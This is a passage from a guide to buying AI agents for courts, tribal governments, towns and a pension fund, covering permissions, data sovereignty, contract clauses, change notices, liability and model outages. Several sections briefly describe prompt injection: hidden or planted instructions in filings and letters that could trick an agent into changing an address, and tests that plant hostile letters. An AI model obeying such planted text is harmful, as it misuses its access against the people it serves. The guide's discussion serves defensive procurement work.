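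Québec's Ministry of Justice hosts the Superior Court's systems and must authorise any technical hire. The court valued the ministry's help with security, but needed to prevent the ministry's choices from influencing how its AI agents worked or what judges could see. This made it hard to share information and ask for outside support. The court had no AI specialists of its own, and concluded that any court deploying agents permanently needs them. When an update to the underlying model changed the agents' behaviour, the court's small team had to retest all nine agents, which delayed the launch by several weeks.

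Full independence is expensive and can leave each court to vet products alone, as the 94 federal court IT departments show. A state's judicial administration can pool that work among its courts without involving another branch of government. New Jersey's judicial administration has built its own AI system for judges, according to Law360.

In the Texas case study, the court's own IT department controls the hardware, software and data. A court that has to use the county's servers can still keep control of the agent. It should at least hold the only administrator account for the agent, approve every change to the agent's instructions, and keep a log that county staff can't edit. It should also hold the encryption keys for sealed documents. County staff could still switch the server off, and everyone would notice, but a quiet change to the instructions might go unseen for months.

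### Questions to ask

The revealing answers below are for the filing agent.

| Question | Evasive answer | Revealing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent return or reject a filing? | "Clerks stay in control." | "No, its account lacks that right. It flags about 140 filings a month for your clerks." |
| What date does a filing carry after the filer corrects it? | "We process filings around the clock." | "The filing website keeps both dates. Your rules decide which one counts, and we have set it to the first." |
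| How does it tell a signed order from a proposed one? | "It recognises over 200 document types." | "It acts only on orders from the judges' signing system. In testing, it labelled three proposed orders as signed, but couldn't act on them." |
| Can it change or delete a docket entry? | "The record is secure." | "It can add entries but not change them. A clerk's correction leaves the old entry visible." |
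| What does it do with text that people can't see? | "Our AI detects manipulation." | "It compares the page image with the stored text and sends differences to a clerk. It misses instructions in visible print." |
| Where do sealed filings go? | "All data is encrypted." | "To the same model as the others, on servers in Virginia. We keep no copy. If a judge seals a filing later, you must also delete it from the search index." |
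| How often is a docket entry wrong? | "It's more accurate than people." | "Nine in 1,000 random entries, compared with 14 for your clerks. Two of the nine were in the wrong case." |
| Which decisions do you consider clerical? | "The AI never makes judicial decisions." | "Here is the list. We had 'untimely' as a defect, and another court made us remove it." |
| Who outside the court can change its instructions or read its logs? | "Only authorised administrators." | "Two people in the county's IT office, until you remove them. Our support team can read logs, but not sealed text." |

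## Tribal and local governments

A tribal government in the United States is sovereign, with its own laws and often its own courts. A city or county gets its powers from its state, whose laws control how it makes purchases and what it must disclose to the public. Tribal and local governments therefore face different legal questions when they buy AI agents.

### Data that belongs to a tribe

The United States recognised 575 tribal nations as of December 2025, according to *Avoiding the next digital divide* (Gray, Satterfield and colleagues, 2026). Tribal data sovereignty is a tribe's authority to decide how anyone collects, stores and uses data about its citizens, lands and culture. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty summarise its requirements in the four CARE principles.

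| Principle | Meaning | What a tribe could ask about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples gain from the use of their data | If the vendor improves its product with our records, what do we get? |
| Authority to control | Indigenous peoples have rights over data about them | Can we stop a record from going to another company? |
| Responsibility | Users of the data show how they support self-determination | Can the vendor list everything it does with our records? |
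| Ethics | Indigenous peoples' rights and well-being guide every use | Who decides that a record is too sensitive for the agent? |

First Nations in Canada use a related framework called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), as *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) explains. Possession is probably the hardest of the four to keep when using an agent, because many agents send whatever they read to a model on another company's servers.

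Neither framework binds a vendor by itself. In *Proactive Solutions in Implementing Tribal Digital Sovereignty*, Leeds, Phillips and Bledsoe Downes point out that a vendor can claim to follow CARE while profiting from a tribe's data. They advise tribes to write the principles into tribal law and contracts, so that breaking them has consequences.

Ordinary privacy forms cover one person's information and consent. But an enrolment record, which shows that somebody is a citizen of the tribe, may also name parents and grandparents, and health data can reveal things about a whole community. In 2004, the Havasupai Tribe sued Arizona State University and its governing board after learning that researchers had used blood samples from a diabetes study in unrelated genetic research. Donors could agree to their own blood tests, but not to genetic research on behalf of the tribe. The case ended in a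 settlement in the tribe's favour.

Removing names may not protect privacy in a small tribe. If a report shows that two people in one village have a rare illness, their neighbours will know who they are. The American Indian Health Commission's *Model Tribal Data Sharing Agreement* (2023) includes guidelines on small numbers for this reason.

A tribe may restrict who can hear a recording of a ceremony, or the season in which it can be heard. If the recording contains no personal information, a privacy form won't flag it, and an agent that can search a shared drive might quote it to any employee who asks a related question.

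### A benefits agent

Suppose a tribe with 6,000 citizens buys an agent for its heating assistance programme, which gets 1,500 applications each winter. The agent reads an application, looks up the applicant's enrolment record and drafts a decision for a benefits officer. To do this, the vendor sends the application and the full record to a model that another company runs.

A vendor can truthfully state on a tribe's privacy form that it doesn't sell personal information, that it encrypts everything, and that applicants tick a box agreeing to the use of their data. The company that supplies its AI model may still receive a quarter of the tribe's enrolment records by spring, along with the names of relatives who never applied, even though the tribal council never decided whether those records could leave the tribe.

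The vendor may reply that the model company doesn't train on customers' data, which is worth having in writing. *Response to Request for Information* (2025), from the National Congress of American Indians, the largest organisation representing tribal nations, urges the federal government to prohibit AI training on data collected to determine programme eligibility unless the tribe gives explicit consent. But even if the model company keeps a promise not to train on the records, it could still store them, have them stolen or have to hand them over to a court.

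The best fix is to send the model company less data. The agent only needs a yes or no on whether the applicant is a citizen, so the tribe's enrolment system could provide that without sharing the record. Applications would still go to the model company, with details such as income, and the council would have to decide whether to accept that. Running a model on the tribe's own servers would avoid the problem, but it costs more and requires skilled staff.

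Open Sovereignty Lab's *About the Playbook* recommends that tribes hold their own encryption keys outside the cloud, so they can refuse or withdraw access. This protects records from the cloud host, but not from an agent with permission to read them, because the agent receives readable text and can forward it.

The agent's account should not have permission to change the enrolment roll, since a wrong entry could affect somebody's citizenship. An officer should also approve every decision, because a wrong refusal in January could leave a family without heat. If the applications arrive over 20 weeks, the officer would review 75 a week, which would take 12.5 hours at ten minutes each.

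### Whose law and which court

Vendors' standard contracts often apply the law of a state such as Delaware or California and send disputes to courts far from the tribe. Leeds and her co-authors write that vendors will often accept tribal law if the tribe insists, particularly if it offers fair arbitration. They give no figures to support this, and a vendor may be less flexible with a tribe buying one small product.

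A contract also matters because federal courts limit tribes' power over outsiders. In *Montana v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that tribes generally lack civil authority over non-members on land that non-Indians own. It made exceptions for outsiders who enter a consensual relationship with the tribe, such as a contract, and for conduct that threatens the tribe's political integrity, economic security, health or welfare.

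The vendor of the benefits agent has a contract with the tribe, but the model company has one only with the vendor. If the model company loses the enrolment records, the tribe may struggle to sue it in tribal court. The tribe's contract with the vendor should make the vendor responsible for the model company's mistakes. The tribe could also ask the model company to accept its terms directly, but a large company may well refuse.

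Sovereign immunity generally prevents anyone from suing a tribe unless the tribe or Congress has allowed it, so a vendor will worry about unpaid bills. Leeds and colleagues warn that a broad waiver can effectively eliminate a tribe's immunity, while refusing any waiver can make the contract unenforceable. They recommend a limited waiver that lists exactly which claims the vendor can bring, where, and for what remedies. For the benefits agent, the tribe might allow only arbitration over unpaid fees, up to the contract price of $60,000.

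A tribe can waive its sovereign immunity in a contract that never mentions immunity. In *C & L Enterprises v. Citizen Band Potawatomi* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a tribe had done so by signing a construction contract with an arbitration clause. The online terms for a free tool may contain a similar clause. An employee who clicks "accept" may have no authority to bind the tribe, but the tribe could still have to argue that in a California court.

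Tribal law can cover some of what contracts miss. Leeds and colleagues suggest applying a digital code to any company that stores tribal government data or collects data from 25 or more citizens. According to *Tribal Nations and AI Governance* (Fitzpatrick, 2025), no federally recognised tribe was believed to have adopted laws on the risks of AI as of September 2025. Some tribes have policies, including Cherokee Nation, which adopted one in August 2025 that encourages its government to use a secure, closed-source model (Marketplace, *How tribal governments are exploring AI use and regulation*, 2025). A policy for employees doesn't bind a vendor unless the contract includes its terms.

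### Federal programmes and missing guidance

Tribes run many federally funded programmes themselves, often under the Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act. The funding can come with rules on purchasing, records and who may see applicants' information. These rules differ between programmes, so a tribe that has checked them for heating assistance should check again before using the same agent for child care.

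Under federal grant guidance revised in 2024, tribes generally follow their own purchasing procedures if they have them, so a tribe can write its data requirements into those procedures. In May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget proposed significant changes to its guidance on federal financial assistance, according to Arizona State University's *Analysis and solutions*.

A tribe may also lose control of information it has to give a federal agency. Gray and colleagues recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, tribes submitted sensitive data to the US Treasury to get relief funds, and the data leaked to other agencies. If an agent prepares these submissions, the tribe should limit which records the agent can include.

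Tribal governments and Native-led organisations don't seem to have published guidance on buying agents. Gray and colleagues, three of whom work at the American Indian Policy Institute, define agentic AI, but their recommendations mostly concern data, staff training and policies. Their most relevant advice for buyers is to check user accounts before connecting AI, because an account may mistakenly have access to sensitive data. In June 2026, Open Sovereignty Lab was still developing its guidance on evaluating vendors.

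Cherokee Nation has built a legal agent with Microsoft Copilot that brings together tribal court decisions and chiefs' executive orders. Legal research is a safer first use than benefits because a lawyer can check what the agent finds before relying on it. For an agent that takes actions, a tribe could combine the allied cyber security agencies' advice on permissions with its own data rules.

### How cities buy AI

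*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes how US cities buy AI, based on interviews with 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities had no capacity to develop their own AI.

For a large purchase, a city typically publishes a request for proposals, scores the replies, watches demonstrations and negotiates a contract. Employees can skip much of this if the price is below a set amount, called a bidding threshold. One procurement director said thresholds direct attention to the riskiest purchases, with price as the measure of risk. Price measures risk reasonably well for school buses, but a cheap agent can still do a lot of damage.

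Suppose a town has a $10,000 procurement threshold, and its parks department pays $300 a month by purchasing card for an agent that handles bookings. At $3,600 a year, the agent falls below the threshold. Once staff connect it to the town's email and payment accounts, it can email every resident and refund every booking. Nobody in IT has seen it, and the town has accepted the vendor's online terms.

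Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI through such alternative routes. They base this on interviews, mostly in large cities, rather than a count of purchases. Smaller places may have even less oversight.

| Route | Why it avoids review | What the town could miss | A cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | An employee pays by card | The parks agent can email every resident | The finance office tells IT about every software purchase |
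| Free trial or gift | The town pays nothing | The agent keeps its access after the trial | Use made-up records and set an end date |
| Added feature | The town has already signed the contract | The permit software gains an agent overnight | Check the settings after each update |
| Another government's contract | That government ran the bidding | Its agent had narrower permissions | Export the agent's rights from the town's own systems |

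AI features added to software that a government already uses can be the hardest to refuse. Six of the 19 employees described struggling to turn off AI features in software their cities depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom over discomfort with its AI notetaker.

A town could instead require a review of any product that can change a record, send a message or spend money, whatever its price. Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews outside the formal purchasing process, which let them examine free and cheap tools. With a short form that takes five minutes, reviewing 200 small purchases a year would take about 17 hours, and only the risky ones would need further review.

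Reviewers also need the power to reject a purchase. One city's IT director rejected a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary", because city policy made that answer unacceptable. Reviewers in other cities lacked that power, and those cities bought from vendors that had failed to meet city standards.

When a town does run a formal tender, it can turn general principles into requirements it can test. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning a principle into a requirement and then into a contract clause. For the booking agent, "human oversight" could become "the agent cannot refund more than $100 until an employee approves". Before accepting the product, the town would request a $101 refund and check that the agent waits for approval, a test that would take only a few minutes. Abbasi and colleagues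 haven't yet tested their method on real purchases.

### Public records and confidential review

State public records laws let residents request many of the documents a local government holds. These laws often exempt trade secrets and some security information, but an official or a judge may not decide what is exempt until somebody requests a document. A vendor answering a town's questions therefore can't be sure who will read the answers, which helps explain why so many completed FactSheets are vague. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest designing disclosures for different audiences.

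Town officials could read sensitive test results on the vendor's system without keeping a copy. The town should ask its lawyer first, because the officials' notes may be public records, and some laws also cover documents that a contractor holds for a government. Alternatively, several towns could hire a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement, reads everything and publishes a short finding.

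Vendors may be franker in a confidential review, though nobody seems to have measured how much. However, residents can't check confidential evidence. A reasonable compromise is to keep the vendor's attack methods confidential but publish what the agent is allowed to do, how often it failed the town's own tests and any serious incidents.

The agent also creates public records, such as its emails to residents. The town must keep them for as long as state law requires and be able to find them when somebody asks. Tribes have more freedom to promise confidentiality, because state public records laws generally don't apply to them.

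### Shared tools and standards

The City of San José founded the GovAI Coalition in November 2023. It had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025, according to GovAI Coalition (2025). Besides its FactSheet, it offers templates for an AI policy, a handbook for carrying it out, an impact assessment form and an incident response plan. Its vendor agreement is an addendum with ten provisions on subjects such as performance, human oversight and auditing. Members can browse more than 50 shared contracts and tell each other about their experiences with vendors.

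The GovAI Coalition released its first templates in March 2024, before most towns were considering agents. The accompanying guide gives leaks of confidential information and repeated inaccurate outputs as examples of AI incidents. A town should add wrongful actions, such as refunding every booking for July, and name the person who can withdraw the agent's credentials outside office hours. If the parks department buys an agent with a purchasing card, the vendor agreement won't help unless someone asks the vendor to sign it.

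IEEE 3119-2025, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out a process for governments buying AI, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. It can help a town decide when to ask questions, but the town still has to add questions about the agent's permissions, tools and delegation. State and county rules on AI are changing, so the town's lawyer should check for new ones before each purchase.

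### What tribes and local governments share

Cherokee Nation, one of the largest tribes, has 59 IT employees to serve more than 450,000 citizens. A small tribe or town may have one IT employee, or only a contractor. One city employee told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy but couldn't tell whether the answers were good. Buyers without specialists should ask for evidence that anyone can judge, such as a refused payment. Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* (2026) suggests asking to see the product in use at a similar agency instead of in a demonstration.

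Short-staffed offices are also tempted by free tools. Marketplace describes a tribal department that puts its data into a chatbot to write a grant application, and the company behind the chatbot may then train its model on that data. An approved tool that does the same job would probably prevent more of this data sharing than a ban.

Small buyers can gain bargaining power by negotiating together. Gray and colleagues suggest a tribal AI consortium, and Leeds and colleagues argue that vendors would have to meet tribes' shared terms or lose the whole tribal market. That threat could influence a company that sells benefits software to tribes, but it is less likely to influence a large model company, for which the whole tribal market is small.

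Shared contracts save legal work but carry over the first buyer's terms. A tribe that joins a state's cooperative contract could end up bound by that state's law and courts, so it should insist on an addendum covering jurisdiction, immunity and data. A town will have fewer terms to change, but it should ask the first buyer what it tested and what has gone wrong since.

### Questions to ask

These questions are for a tribal government, with revealing answers for the benefits agent.

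| Question | Evasive answer | Revealing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which enrolment data leaves our systems? | "We never sell personal data." | "Normally the whole record goes to the model company. We can send a yes or no instead, which takes a week to set up." |
| What may you keep or learn from our records? | "Only anonymous data." | "Our standard contract lets us keep totals. With 6,000 citizens, some could identify people, so we have removed that clause." |
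| Can the agent reach cultural records? | "It follows your existing permissions." | "Not the cultural office's folder. But we found two recordings on a shared drive it can search, so you should move them." |
| Which court would hear a dispute? | "Our terms are industry standard." | "Yours, for claims against us. The model company accepts only California courts, so we answer to you for its mistakes." |
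| What immunity would we waive? | "That's routine legal language." | "Only for unpaid fees, up to $60,000. The optional translation tool has broader terms, so leave it off until your lawyer reads them." |
| Which federal programme rules have you checked? | "We comply with all federal laws." | "Heating assistance. We haven't checked child care." |

These are for a local government, with revealing answers for the booking agent.

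| Question | Evasive answer | Revealing answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can the cheapest plan do? | "It's perfect for small teams." | "The same as the full plan. It can email every resident in your booking system unless you set a limit." |
| What happens when the free trial ends? | "You can cancel at any time." | "It stops taking bookings but can still read your email until you remove it. The usual price is $300 a month." |
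| Which AI features can you add without a new contract? | "We're always innovating." | "Any of them. They arrive switched on unless your administrator changes this setting." |
| Who negotiated the contract we would be joining, and what did they test? | "Hundreds of cities trust us." | "A county in Ohio. It tested bookings but not refunds. Here is the person to call." |
| What would you show a reviewer but not put in writing? | "That's proprietary." | "Our attack tests. Your reviewer can read them here, and you can publish the failure rate." |
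| Can you find the agent's messages for a records request? | "All data is stored securely." | "Yes, by resident and date, for three years. We don't keep drafts it never sent, so check whether your state requires them." |

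## Contract terms and changes after signing

Suppose the pension fund buys its agent in January after getting good answers to its questions. An export shows that the agent can edit addresses but not bank accounts, the vendor has named the model and the tools, and a test on 300 letters produced no failures. By June, all of this could be out of date, even though the vendor answered honestly. The vendor may have replaced the model or added a tool, and the fund's own IT staff may have given the agent a broader role to fix an error message.

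### Agents nobody decided to buy

The fund can also acquire an agent through software it already owns. Topedia's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites* (2026) reported that Microsoft would switch Copilot on from mid-June in SharePoint, where many offices keep shared documents. Licensed staff with editing rights can ask it to reorganise a library or to create and update documents. Copilot works within the user's existing permissions, so a list of access rights would look the same even though a clerk can now change thousands of documents with one request. Topedia advises administrators to set their opt-out explicitly and check it again after the rollout.

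Vendors may also treat silence as consent. On 9 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) told customers that Copilot could use models that OpenAI runs on its own servers. The setting was off, but Microsoft would switch it on for eligible customers on 24 July unless an administrator chose "No users". That gave administrators 15 days to opt out. Berry (2026) confirms that the models were on from 24 July. In January, Microsoft had enabled Anthropic's models by default for most commercial customers, but not in the EU or the UK.

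A general off switch may not turn off every agent. Researcher and Analyst stay available to licensed users even when an administrator has disabled agents, according to Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025). Microsoft also lets customers subscribe to notices of changes to its list of AI subcontractors. The fund should send these notices to a shared mailbox that somebody reads every week.

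Staff can bring in agents too. A clerk might connect an agent from a personal subscription to the fund's email to clear a backlog. The fund then has no contract with the company that runs the agent, and the agent has access to work email under consumer terms the clerk accepted. Sircar (2026), in *Pre-Contract Due Diligence And Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements*, points out that employees undermine a ban on training with customer data if they upload the same data to an unapproved tool.

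The fund's administrators can usually require approval before any outside app connects to a work account, and can review existing connections monthly. These controls won't catch an agent that works inside the clerk's browser, where the clerk has already signed in, so the fund also needs to control browser extensions and other software that staff install.

### What counts as a material change

For an agent, a material change is any change that could make one of the buyer's recorded answers false, whoever makes it. It includes changes to:

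- the agent's rights, limits and approval gates
- its tools and their descriptions
- whose authority it uses and whose names the log records
- the model, its instructions and its filters
- which companies receive data, and how long they keep it

An ordinary software update changes none of these. A security patch is usually an ordinary update, and the vendor should install it at once, without waiting out a notice period. The fund can export the agent's rights afterwards to check that the patch didn't reset any of them.

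The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) define a "substantial modification" more narrowly, as a change that the supplier's first assessment didn't foresee or plan and that affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's intended purpose. A vendor that planned from the start to replace its model every few months could argue that none of the replacements is a substantial modification.

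Three borderline cases show how the broader definition works.

**A different company may run the same model.** Microsoft offered GPT-5.6 both through its own service and on OpenAI's servers. Moving from one to the other probably wouldn't change how the agent reads a letter, but it would send members' letters to a different company. The change is material, but the fund only needs to review the data terms and can skip the 300 trials.

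If the vendor redesigns only the page where clerks approve replies, new colours are an ordinary update. Removing the member's original letter from the page is a material change, because Hossain and colleagues found that what reviewers see affects what they catch.

In July 2026, Anthropic added a filter to its Fable 5 model that blocks some requests about cybersecurity and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often. A pension fund's letters should rarely trigger it, but the change is material because a second model can now do some of the work. If the fund reruns its test letters and the filter redirects none of them, the fund can approve the change the same day.

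A new model can also make a vendor's earlier answer about data retention out of date. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists models whose prompts and replies the company keeps for at least 30 days by default, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. If the fund's vendor had promised that nobody would store members' letters, an upgrade to one of these models could break that promise. Anthropic offers eligible customers a temporary exception, which it can withdraw. Hospitals also need to check their setup, because Anthropic allows these models under its HIPAA agreement only in certain configurations.

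### Clauses that turn answers into duties

Sircar suggests turning each finding into a term. A weakness in security becomes a security commitment, a worrying subcontractor becomes a right of approval, and a limit on the model's performance becomes a condition for accepting the product. For the pension fund, the main clauses could look like this:

| Clause | What it should require | What the fund can do without it |
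|---|---|---|
| Permissions and tools schedule | The agent may use only the rights and tools on an attached list | Compare a fresh export with the old one every month |
| Notice and re-approval | 30 days' notice of a material change, which stays off until the fund agrees | Switch the agent off after each update until staff have checked it |
| Logs | Access at any time, and retention for as long as the fund's own records rules require | Export the logs every week |
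| Audit and testing | The right to repeat its tests and plant hostile letters | Test its own pension system's limits |
| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours if the agent acts outside the schedule, even if no data leaks | Set alerts in its own systems, which will miss incidents at the vendor |
| Subcontractors | A named list, a right to object, and a vendor that answers for their mistakes | Send them less data |
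| Liability | Payment for losses the vendor causes | Lower the agent's limits and buy insurance |
| Exit | Return of records, then deletion by every company that holds them | Cancel the agent's access, but not delete the vendor's copies |

The European clauses provide wording for several of these. They require the supplier to test in the buyer's own environment on request, correct any breach immediately, hand over its logs at the end of the contract and destroy the buyer's data when asked. Real-time access to logs is optional. The supplier must reassess the system after a substantial modification, but it assesses its own work, so the fund would still want to add its right of approval. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, says private companies can also draw on the clauses for their own contracts.

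Sanchez-Graells notes in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses contain no liability terms and that the annex for accuracy levels is empty. He argues that few public buyers have the skill to fill it in, so vendors will largely write their own requirements. This is a fair criticism, but a buyer that has run its own trials can use the results to fill in the annex. The pension fund could attach its export to the annex that describes the system and its test results to the annex on accuracy.

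Re-approval takes fairly little work. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about one every 11 weeks. If the vendor adopted each new version and the fund spent ten hours checking 300 trials by hand each time, re-approval would take about 50 hours a year.

### What vendors resist

The best-known figures on AI contracts come from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. It shared some of its data with Olga Mack, a lawyer who lectures at Berkeley. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI vendors' contracts with those for online software in general.

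| Term | AI contracts | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Covers customers against other companies' intellectual property claims | 33% | 58% |
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Claims more rights over customer data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |

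These figures come from a count of contract terms, not a survey of buyers. Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts or any figures for change notices, logs or audits. The data dates from early 2025 at the latest, before most institutions were buying agents. Still, the gap is wide for the promise a buyer most needs, that the product does what its documentation says.

Vendors argue that firm warranties are hard to honour because AI models are probabilistic. This is a fair objection to warranties about an agent's behaviour. For example, an agent that gets one letter in 500 wrong may be more accurate than the clerks, but if the contract requires no failures in 300 test letters, it would fail by chance 45% of the time. If the contract allows one failure, the same agent passes about 88% of the time.

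The argument doesn't apply to permissions, tools or logs, because ordinary code controls them. A vendor can promise outright that the agent's account has no permission to edit bank details, or that the log names the clerk. The fund should ask for firm warranties on these and a measured failure rate for the rest. It can also define "documentation" to include the schedule of permissions, so that a standard warranty covers it.

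### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

Suppose an update that the fund never approved makes the agent save new addresses to the wrong members' records. The fund mails 1,500 members' statements to strangers, and fixing the error costs $80 a member, or $120,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of $48,000, the fund pays the other $72,000. The intellectual property cover that a third of AI vendors offer would not help, because nobody claims the agent copied anything.

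Liability is divided fairly when it falls on the side that had control. The vendor should pay, under a higher cap, when the agent acts outside the schedule or after a change the fund hadn't approved, and the fund should pay when it gave the agent a permission the agent didn't need. Sircar warns that a customer who changes the vendor's default settings may become responsible for the result, so both sides should record who chose each setting.

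Liability for prompt injection is harder to assign. If a thief uses a letter to trick the agent into changing an address, the agent has misused a permission it needs for its job, and neither side could have ruled this out. One workable rule is that the vendor pays for the loss if the agent obeys planted letters in new tests more often than the contract allows, and the fund pays otherwise.

The fund's lawyers should also look for a common term that makes customers responsible for everything done under their accounts. The agent works under an account that the fund issued, so this term could make the fund responsible for all the agent's mistakes.

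### When a model disappears

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, released three days earlier, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government was worried about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were offline by that evening, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day on Anthropic's own services and was to return later on other companies' clouds.

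An agent that depended on Fable 5 would have been down for about 19 days. The pension fund would have received about 1,270 letters in that time. Answering them by hand at ten minutes each would have taken 211 hours, or nearly three weeks for two clerks. The table shows how well common contract terms would have protected the buyer.

| Term | What would have happened in June | A better term |
|---|---|---|
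| 30 days' notice of changes | The vendor had no notice to pass on | If the law forces a change, notice within hours that names any replacement model |
| 99.9% uptime | A credit for part of the monthly fee at best, and many contracts exclude legal orders | A right to leave with a refund after ten days |
| Always the latest model | The agent moves to Fable 5 on Tuesday and loses it on Friday | No new model until the fund approves it |
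| A fallback model of the vendor's choice | The agent restarts on a model the fund never tested | A named fallback that has passed the fund's trials |
| Automatic return | Fable 5 comes back with a new filter | The fund approves the return |

A fund that took 30 days to approve new models would still have been using the old model and might not have noticed the order. The re-approval clause can therefore prevent an outage as well as an untested change. It works only while the vendor keeps the old model running, so the contract should specify how long the vendor must do so.

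Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that switching to another model may need its own review of data handling and validation. Testing a fallback in advance would take the fund about ten hours, compared with the 211 hours of clerks' work. The law firm calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, so nobody can say how often it will happen again. But the fallback would also help when vendors retire models or go out of business.

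The vendor may also stop the service itself. Above the Law (2026) describes an agreement that let a vendor suspend its platform without liability for a wide range of reasons, including its own operational problems. The customer had no matching right to terminate. Sweeney (2026) argues in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing* that only having other options protects a buyer while the damage is happening, since contracts compensate afterward. For the pension fund, those options are a tested second model and two clerks who still know how to do the work.

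### Leaving

When the contract ends, the fund should first disable the agent's accounts, tokens and triggers itself, then try an old token to confirm that it fails. It should then collect its records and logs in a format that other software can read. It should ask the vendor for deletion only after that, because earlier deletion may destroy evidence for a later dispute.

The deletion clause needs to cover prompts, the agent's memory and the copies that subcontractors hold. A promise of immediate deletion may be impossible to keep if the model company stores prompts for 30 days, so a fixed date is more useful. The agreement that Above the Law describes gave the vendor a permanent licence to any customer data it had turned into "Aggregated Statistics", and set no standard for anonymizing the data. The fund has to strike out a term like that before signing.

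### Buyers who cannot negotiate

Many buyers will object that they can't negotiate these terms. Vendors write one contract for thousands of customers, and Mack (2025) acknowledges in *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts* that mid-sized buyers often accept it unchanged. A small fund that asks for eight special clauses may get a refusal or no reply.

Buyers have more influence when they share a contract or make the same complaint. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic eased its 30-day data retention rule after business customers objected. Those customers were presumably large, though, and Anthropic gave the easier terms only to those it considered eligible.

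The fund can limit its deployment without anyone else's consent. It can block bank account changes in its own pension system, keep the agent to drafting and choose "No users" for a new model company. For buyers that can't change the contract, Sircar recommends internal rules on how staff may use the product. But as the table of clauses shows, the fund has only weak substitutes for contract terms on incident notice, liability and deletion, so a buyer with little bargaining power should use it to negotiate those three.

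The last reply is to refuse the contract, which is often easier for a small buyer than for a large one. The pension fund would need about 333 hours a month to answer its 2,000 letters by hand. A fund with 100 letters would need about 17 hours, and could reasonably decide that saving that time isn't worth signing a contract that lets the vendor change the agent at any time and owe almost nothing if it goes wrong.
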